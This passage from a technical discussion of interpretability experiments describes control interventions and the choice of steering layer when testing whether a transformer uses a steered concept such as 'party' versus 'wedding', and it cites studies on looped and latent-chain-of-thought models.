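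Another control replaces the vector at "party" with one from a different sentence about an ordinary party. The answers should stay the same. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) used a similar control for chains of ten facts. Replacing an intermediate state with one for a different entity redirected the later steps. When the replacement came from a different chain but represented the same entity, the final answer stayed the same in more than 98% of cases.

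The effect of an intervention can depend on when it is made. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied models that reason through a series of internal vectors instead of written words. In 90% of cases, swapping an intermediate state at the start of the series changed the answer to the one the new state implied. A swap at the fifth vector did so in only 0.5% of cases, apparently because the model had already used the information. Similarly, if the model has passed the information from "party" to later tokens by layer 15, adding the wedding vector at layer 20 may not change the answers, even though the model does use what that token represents. The test should therefore cover several steering layers.

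If the answers about the party shift towards "two", "no" and "yes" while those about the meeting stay the same, that is good evidence that the model computes with the new meaning. If the steered model writes about a bride but still answers that the same celebration will happen next year, the vector has changed the words the model uses more than how it represents the party.
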